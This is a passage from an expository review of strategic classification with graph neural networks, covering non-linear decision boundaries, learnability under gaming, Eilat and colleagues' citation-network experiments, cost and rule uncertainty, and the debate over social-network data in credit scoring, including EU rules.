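The crossing-point formula requires the score to be linear in the features that users change. Eilat and colleagues also justify using a linear model by citing evidence that linear GNNs match the best models on several tasks. Newer results weaken that argument. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) compares a linear model with non-linear versions of it, and on every dataset at least one non-linear version is more accurate, in one case by 11 percentage points. Linearity can therefore reduce accuracy even when users do not change their features.

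The formula still works if the score is partly non-linear. Levanon and Rosenfeld point out that the score has to be linear only in the features that users can change. For example, a lender could pass an applicant's age through a neural network and add the result to the score, because the applicant cannot change that result.

Raising the threshold undoes the effect of gaming when the score is linear in the features that people can change, because everyone moves in the same direction. If the score is non-linear in those features, gaming can also change the boundary's shape. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld studied this case for users without a graph. Users approach a curved boundary from different directions, and the accepted region grows by d on every side. If d = 2, a circular accepted region of radius 1 grows to radius 3, and a circular rejected region of radius 1 inside an accepted area disappears.

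Therefore, no rule can produce certain boundaries. The region a system ends up accepting can't be smaller than a circle of radius d, because everyone within that distance of an accepted point will move to it. The region also can't be a narrow strip or have sharp corners. Neural networks can normally approximate any boundary, but not when users are strategic.

The loss of accuracy can be large. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld give an example in which people stand at whole numbers along a line and their labels alternate between positive and negative. A sufficiently wavy rule classifies them all correctly if nobody moves. If everyone can move up to 2, no rule classifies more than 70% of them correctly, and this limit falls towards 50% as the distance they can move grows. Their simulations with two overlapping groups were less extreme. The best non-linear rule was not perfectly accurate under gaming,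 but it still did much better than the best linear rule when the groups overlapped heavily. These rules were the best fits to samples of 50 points, so the results show how well a rule can fit known cases, not how well it would predict new ones.

Gaming also affects whether a system can learn a good rule from examples. The standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. A family is learnable if this number is finite. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld found that gaming can raise the VC dimension or lower it, in some cases from infinity to 0, and conjectured that a learnable family stays learnable under the usual distance-based cost functions.

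Filmus, Moran, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) disproved the conjecture in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*. A simplified version of their counterexample has one rule for every set of whole numbers from 1 to n. Each rule accepts one point just above each number in its set, with a tiny offset that is different for every rule. No two rules accept the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. If people can move by up to a third, and one person starts a third above each whole number from 1 to n, each person can reach an accepted point exactly when their number is in the set. The rules can then label these n people in every possible way. In the full construction, movement makes the VC dimension infinite. Such rules are artificial, and Filmus and colleagues also proved that a learnable set of rules remains learnable when arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms are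 enough to describe both the rules and the possible moves. This covers the common kinds of neural network.

A learnable family still needs a practical training method, and non-linear rules generally have no formula for the crossing point. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, search numerically for the lowest-cost change, below a cost of 2, that gets a positive prediction. They then train neural networks on the result, accounting for how each response shifts when the rule changes. On nine datasets, the full method was the most accurate under simulated gaming on six and tied with ordinary training on a seventh. Most gains over ordinary training were 1 to 5 percentage points. On one dataset it reached only 64% accuracy, while a simpler variant that ignored the shift in responses reached 86%.

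Geary and colleagues treat each person separately. On a graph, their search would have to run again for every user in every round. A non-linear GNN could also break the guarantee that each user moves at most once, because that guarantee holds only if a neighbour's move never lowers anyone's score.

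## Testing the classifier and deciding whether to use the graph

Besides the artificial data, Eilat and colleagues tested their method on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, three citation networks that researchers often use to compare GNNs. Each node is a scientific paper and each edge is a citation. The graphs and features are real, but the strategic behaviour is simulated because papers can't respond to a classifier.

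### The test on citation networks

Each paper represents a user. Eilat and colleagues merged the papers' several subject classes into one positive and one negative class, usually choosing the most balanced split. On PubMed, which has only three classes, the most balanced split gave unstable results, so they used a less balanced one. The data include the links between papers but not which paper cites the other, so they pointed every edge at the paper with fewer links, which lets well-connected papers influence many others. They also removed every test paper that a training paper could influence, which left 577 of the 1,000 test papers on Cora, 721 on CiteSeer and 941 on PubMed.

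Eilat and colleagues let users move a distance of at most 0.25. They chose the middle of the range from 0 to 0.5 because a limit of around 0.5 would let users move almost anywhere. Training simulated three response rounds (T = 3), while the test applied the true rule until nobody moved.

| Accuracy (%) | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-strategic benchmark | 87.95 | 77.11 | 91.34 |
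| Naive classifier under gaming | 52.56 | 61.06 | 19.02 |
| Robust classifier under gaming | 77.51 | 75.21 | 82.41 |
| Share of the loss recovered | 70 | 88 | 88 |
| Rejecting everyone | 64 | 51 | 82 |

Gaming lowered the naive classifier's accuracy by 35 percentage points on Cora, 16 on CiteSeer and 72 on PubMed. Robust training recovered about 70%, 88% and 88% of those losses, respectively. The paper prints the percentage-point losses beside its statement that robust training recovers most of the drop, so they are easy to mistake for the shares recovered.

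The size of the losses depends partly on the set-up. Eilat and colleagues looked for classes that would sustain strategic movement, and they directed the edges so that central users would have more influence. The simulated users also follow the response model that the robust classifier trains on, so the test doesn't measure how well the classifier would perform on people who behave differently.

### Comparison with rejecting everyone

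Only 18% of PubMed's test papers are positive, so a rule that rejected every paper would be about 82% accurate, almost the same as the robust classifier. Replacing the naive classifier with that rule would recover about 87% of the loss. The naive classifier's 19% accuracy is close to the 18% that accepting every paper would score, which suggests that it predicted positive for nearly all of them.

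PubMed accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the robust classifier can identify positive users. This is an inference from the class sizes, since Eilat and colleagues don't make the comparison. Accuracy varied a little across their five runs, so the classifier can't have rejected everyone in all of them, but it may have come close. A classifier that accepted half of the truly positive papers and 11% of the truly negative ones would also score 82%. A lender would care about the difference, because a classifier that rejects everyone makes no loans. The acceptance rates of truly positive and truly negative papers after everyone has responded would show how well the classifier identifies positives, but Eilat and colleagues don't report them for the citation networks.

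The evidence from the other two networks is better. Rejecting everyone would score about 64% on Cora and 51% on CiteSeer, well below the robust classifier. On Cora, rejecting everyone would beat the naive classifier by 11 points.

### Changing the distance and the number of rounds

On Cora and CiteSeer, accuracy fell as users became able to move further, but the robust classifier recovered a fairly stable share of the loss. On PubMed, the robust classifier kept about 92% of the benchmark's accuracy, which Eilat and colleagues interpret as resilience to this greater freedom to move. A rule that rejected everyone would be just as resilient and would keep 90% of the benchmark's accuracy.

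On CiteSeer, the robust classifier slightly beat the benchmark when users could move only a short distance. A finer test, in steps of 0.01, found a small but consistent gain up to a distance of about 0.17. The gain may come from truly positive users crossing the threshold, as it did on the artificial data. At a distance of 0.25, the robust classifier was 2 points below the benchmark.

Accuracy rose with the number of layers, T, on all three networks and levelled off at about three, although responses took 7 to 11 rounds to settle. One layer gave 65% to 91% of the optimal accuracy, depending on the network. Results stayed about the same up to ten layers, so simulating a few too many rounds seems safer than simulating too few.

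### Whether the graph helped

Every classifier in the table uses the graph, so the table can't show whether using it was a good idea. An experiment on central users provides better evidence. Eilat and colleagues ranked papers by how many others they influence and cut the outgoing links of the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on until no links remained. For comparison, they also cut links in random order.

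On Cora, links raised accuracy when nobody moved, and the links of central papers helped most. When users gamed the naive classifier, more links lowered its accuracy, especially when central papers kept theirs, and nearly half of all users moved. Robust training halved the share of users who moved, and which papers lost their links then made little difference.

But on all three networks, the robust classifier also became slightly less accurate as the number of links grew, and it did a little better with no graph. On CiteSeer and PubMed, links didn't help even when nobody moved. Robust training therefore limited the harm from the graph, but a system facing gaming would have gained no accuracy by using it. The graph did raise robust accuracy on the artificial data. SGC's fixed weights, which can give neighbours too much influence, may be part of the reason for the difference.

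Eilat and colleagues report that some users in this experiment moved under the robust classifier without crossing the threshold. Their response model rules this out, because users move only in order to cross, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. One possible cause is rounding errors that leave users just short of the threshold, which would also affect the accuracy figures.

### Checks before adding network data

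A lender or platform that is considering network data could start with four checks:

1. Simulate responses first, then compare a robust classifier that uses the graph with a robust classifier that doesn't. On Cora, a comparison on unaltered data would have favoured the graph.
2. Measure acceptance rates and average costs separately for truly positive and truly negative users. Overall accuracy can hide a rule that accepts almost nobody, or one that makes most truly positive users pay. A lender knows repayment outcomes only for people it lent to, so this check may need a trial in which it also approves some applicants it would normally refuse.
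3. Cut the links of the most central users and retrain. If accuracy under gaming changes much more than it does after cutting random links, a few people have a lot of control over other people's results.
4. Test the classifier with costs other than those assumed in training. Eilat and colleagues vary how far users can move, but the classifier always trains with the correct distance.

These simulations still depend on the model's assumptions about what the system and its users know and what users can change. Other research relaxes several of these assumptions, but not within the graph model.

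### If the system is wrong about the costs

*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a system that must commit to one rule without knowing exactly how hard it is for users to make changes. The paper's formula for normally distributed classes applies to the earlier example without a graph, in which each person has a single number and can move it by up to 2. A threshold of 2 gives 84% accuracy if that limit is correct, but only 74% if the true limit is 1 or 3.

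Deliberately overestimating how far users can move doesn't solve the problem. If the system assumes a distance of 3 when the true distance is 1, accuracy is only 58%, as low as when it ignored gaming. The threshold is then too high for truly positive users to correct a wrong prediction by moving.

Errors in the cost matter most for features that cost little to change. If a change costs 0.10 per unit, users will move up to 20 units, but at 0.11 they will move only up to about 18. For a feature that costs 1 per unit, the same error of 0.01 alters the distance by just 0.02. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also prove that for any error in the relative costs of features, however small, there is some population on which a rule that looks perfect in training does no better than guessing. They construct that population to be as difficult as possible, so the result limits what can be guaranteed but doesn't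 predict how a rule will perform in practice.

Their remedy is to specify a range of plausible costs and train for the worst case within it. The algorithm repeatedly finds the cost under which the current rule performs worst, then adjusts the rule to perform better under that cost. The search is manageable because the cost affects the result only through one number, the most that users can raise their own scores. On a graph, neighbours' moves also raise users' scores, so the method would need extending.

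### If users are unsure of the rule

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) starts from the observation that people who can't see the rule will still try to improve their results. Keeping the rule secret therefore may not prevent gaming.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study partial secrecy, where the system publishes a set of possible rules and privately uses one of them. Users are cautious and move only if they can reach a point that every rule in the set would accept.

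Suppose the true threshold in the single-number example is 0, but users know only that it lies between 0 and 2. Moving to 2 isn't worthwhile for users below 0, so they stay put and the system rejects them. Users between 0 and 2 move to 2, although they would have passed anyway. Accuracy is 84%, and truly positive users incur the same costs as they would with a public threshold of 2. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove more generally that an uncertain threshold has the same effect on predictions as higher costs of moving, and can't raise the best possible accuracy.

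Publishing a list of quite different rules can raise accuracy. Users who try to satisfy all of them face a boundary with corners, even if each rule is linear. In one artificial test, accuracy under gaming was 63% with ordinary training, 88% with standard robust training, 95% with a list of two rules and 99% with a list of three. In tests on American employment data, accuracy also improved as the researchers allowed more ambiguity, but then it levelled off and the system stopped using the extra freedom. The best amount of ambiguity was usually between full disclosure and full secrecy.

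These results rely on simulated users who prepare for the worst case. People who are willing to gamble would move more often. On a graph, users may also be unsure about their friends' features, which this model doesn't cover. One cautious user who stays put could stop a cascade, so ambiguity might have larger effects with a graph than without one.

### If users choose their connections

Wei and colleagues model a lender that sees imperfect data on each applicant and the applicant's friends. People enjoy the company of others like themselves, but they also want a high score, so they turn away some people with lower scores. Friendship requires both sides to agree, so people cannot all link to the most creditworthy people.

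This leaves applicants with fewer but more similar friends, and the lender learns more from each one. The net effect on accuracy depends on how good the lender's data are. Wei and colleagues measure information as the inverse of the expected squared error. Suppose the average number of friends falls from ten to about seven. If the data on each person have a value of 4 on this scale, the friends' total contribution rises from 8 to 9.4. If the data have a value of 1, it falls from 5 to 4.7. Lenders turn to social data mainly because applicants lack good records, so the second case may be more relevant.

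In a version with two types of borrower, people with poor credit avoid each other, because each link between them lowers both scores. The threat of exclusion can also push them to become more creditworthy. The model of Eilat and colleagues treats true labels as fixed, so it leaves out this real improvement.

*Credit Scoring by Incorporating Dynamic Networked Information* (2019) models the process as repeated. At each step, clients form financial ties based on their own credit and the scores the lender has reported for others. The lender sees only part of the resulting network.

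Tests on a fixed graph miss this choice, but a simulation of the graph model could include it by letting users drop links at a cost. In an earlier example, a user at +0.5 has a friend at −1.5, who lowers their embedding to −0.5. The user can get a positive prediction either by changing their features, at a cost of 1, or by ending the friendship. They will end it if it is worth less than 1 to them.

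### Lenddo and the dispute over social data

The credit-scoring company Lenddo reportedly considered applicants' education, jobs, followers and friends, as well as information about those friends. According to Wei and colleagues, it got applicants' consent to scan accounts such as Facebook, Gmail and LinkedIn, and sometimes their phone activity. It operated in Mexico, Colombia and the Philippines.

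The case for such scoring is that it can reach people whom banks ignore. INFORMS's *No credit history?* (2016), a press release on the study by Wei and colleagues, says hundreds of millions of people in poorer countries can't get credit because their records are missing or inadequate. It also says social data make more credit available to society as a whole.

The argument against using the graph is that it penalizes people for their friends' records. Two applicants with identical financial histories can get different scores. Wei and colleagues say their results support concerns raised by consumer advocates and American regulators. Using the graph mainly helps applicants with creditworthy friends, and someone with neither a financial history nor such friends may be no better off.

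Eilat and colleagues say in their ethics statement that whether to use social data has no simple right or wrong answer. They note that critics accuse Lenddo of discriminating against applicants based on whom they associate with or who associates with them, while supporters say it helps deserving people whom conventional scoring would reject. They also warn that a classifier trained to anticipate responses can steer people towards certain outcomes, perhaps unintentionally. They want transparency and accountability about how, when and why systems use social data, and say that regulation often lags far behind.

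The European Union has since restricted the practice for consumer credit. Under a 2023 directive, lenders must assess applicants using relevant information about their income, expenses and other economic circumstances. According to the European Parliament's summary, social networks don't count as an external source for this purpose. Article 19, in the copy on the legal website Lawplayer, also bars lenders from processing social-network data that they find in credit databases. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives the implementation date as 20 November 2026. Under these rules, a European consumer lender can't justify a Lenddo-style score by showing that it is accurate. The restriction may not settle whether a lender can build a graph from other data, such as payments between its customers.

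### Accuracy and welfare

Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) later questioned whether accuracy should be the only goal. In *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, they argue that predictions about people usually decide who gets something scarce, and that research on strategic behaviour models what users want but still focuses mainly on accuracy.

They give the example of a school that uses predictions to choose students for extra help with a graduation exam. An accurate model may predict who would benefit from the help, but not who would accept a place or how much passing would matter to each student. They propose measuring welfare as

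E[w(x) u(x, y; π)]

where π is the policy that turns predictions into decisions, u is a user's benefit under that policy, and w is the weight a social planner gives to that user. Equal weights are a value judgement too. Rosenfeld and Xu still want accurate predictions, but as a means of increasing welfare.

In the single-number example, raising the threshold from 0 to 2 restores accuracy under gaming but cuts the average net benefit to truly positive users from 1.92 to 1.00. Net benefit here is 2 for being accepted, minus the cost of moving. The higher threshold may still be right, because bad loans also have costs.

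Optimizing for welfare also requires knowing how much users stand to gain, which they may exaggerate. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* proposes an auction designed to give users a reason to report honestly, and defines welfare as the average gain from correct predictions. That definition fits lending poorly, because an applicant who would default gains nothing from being correctly refused a loan.
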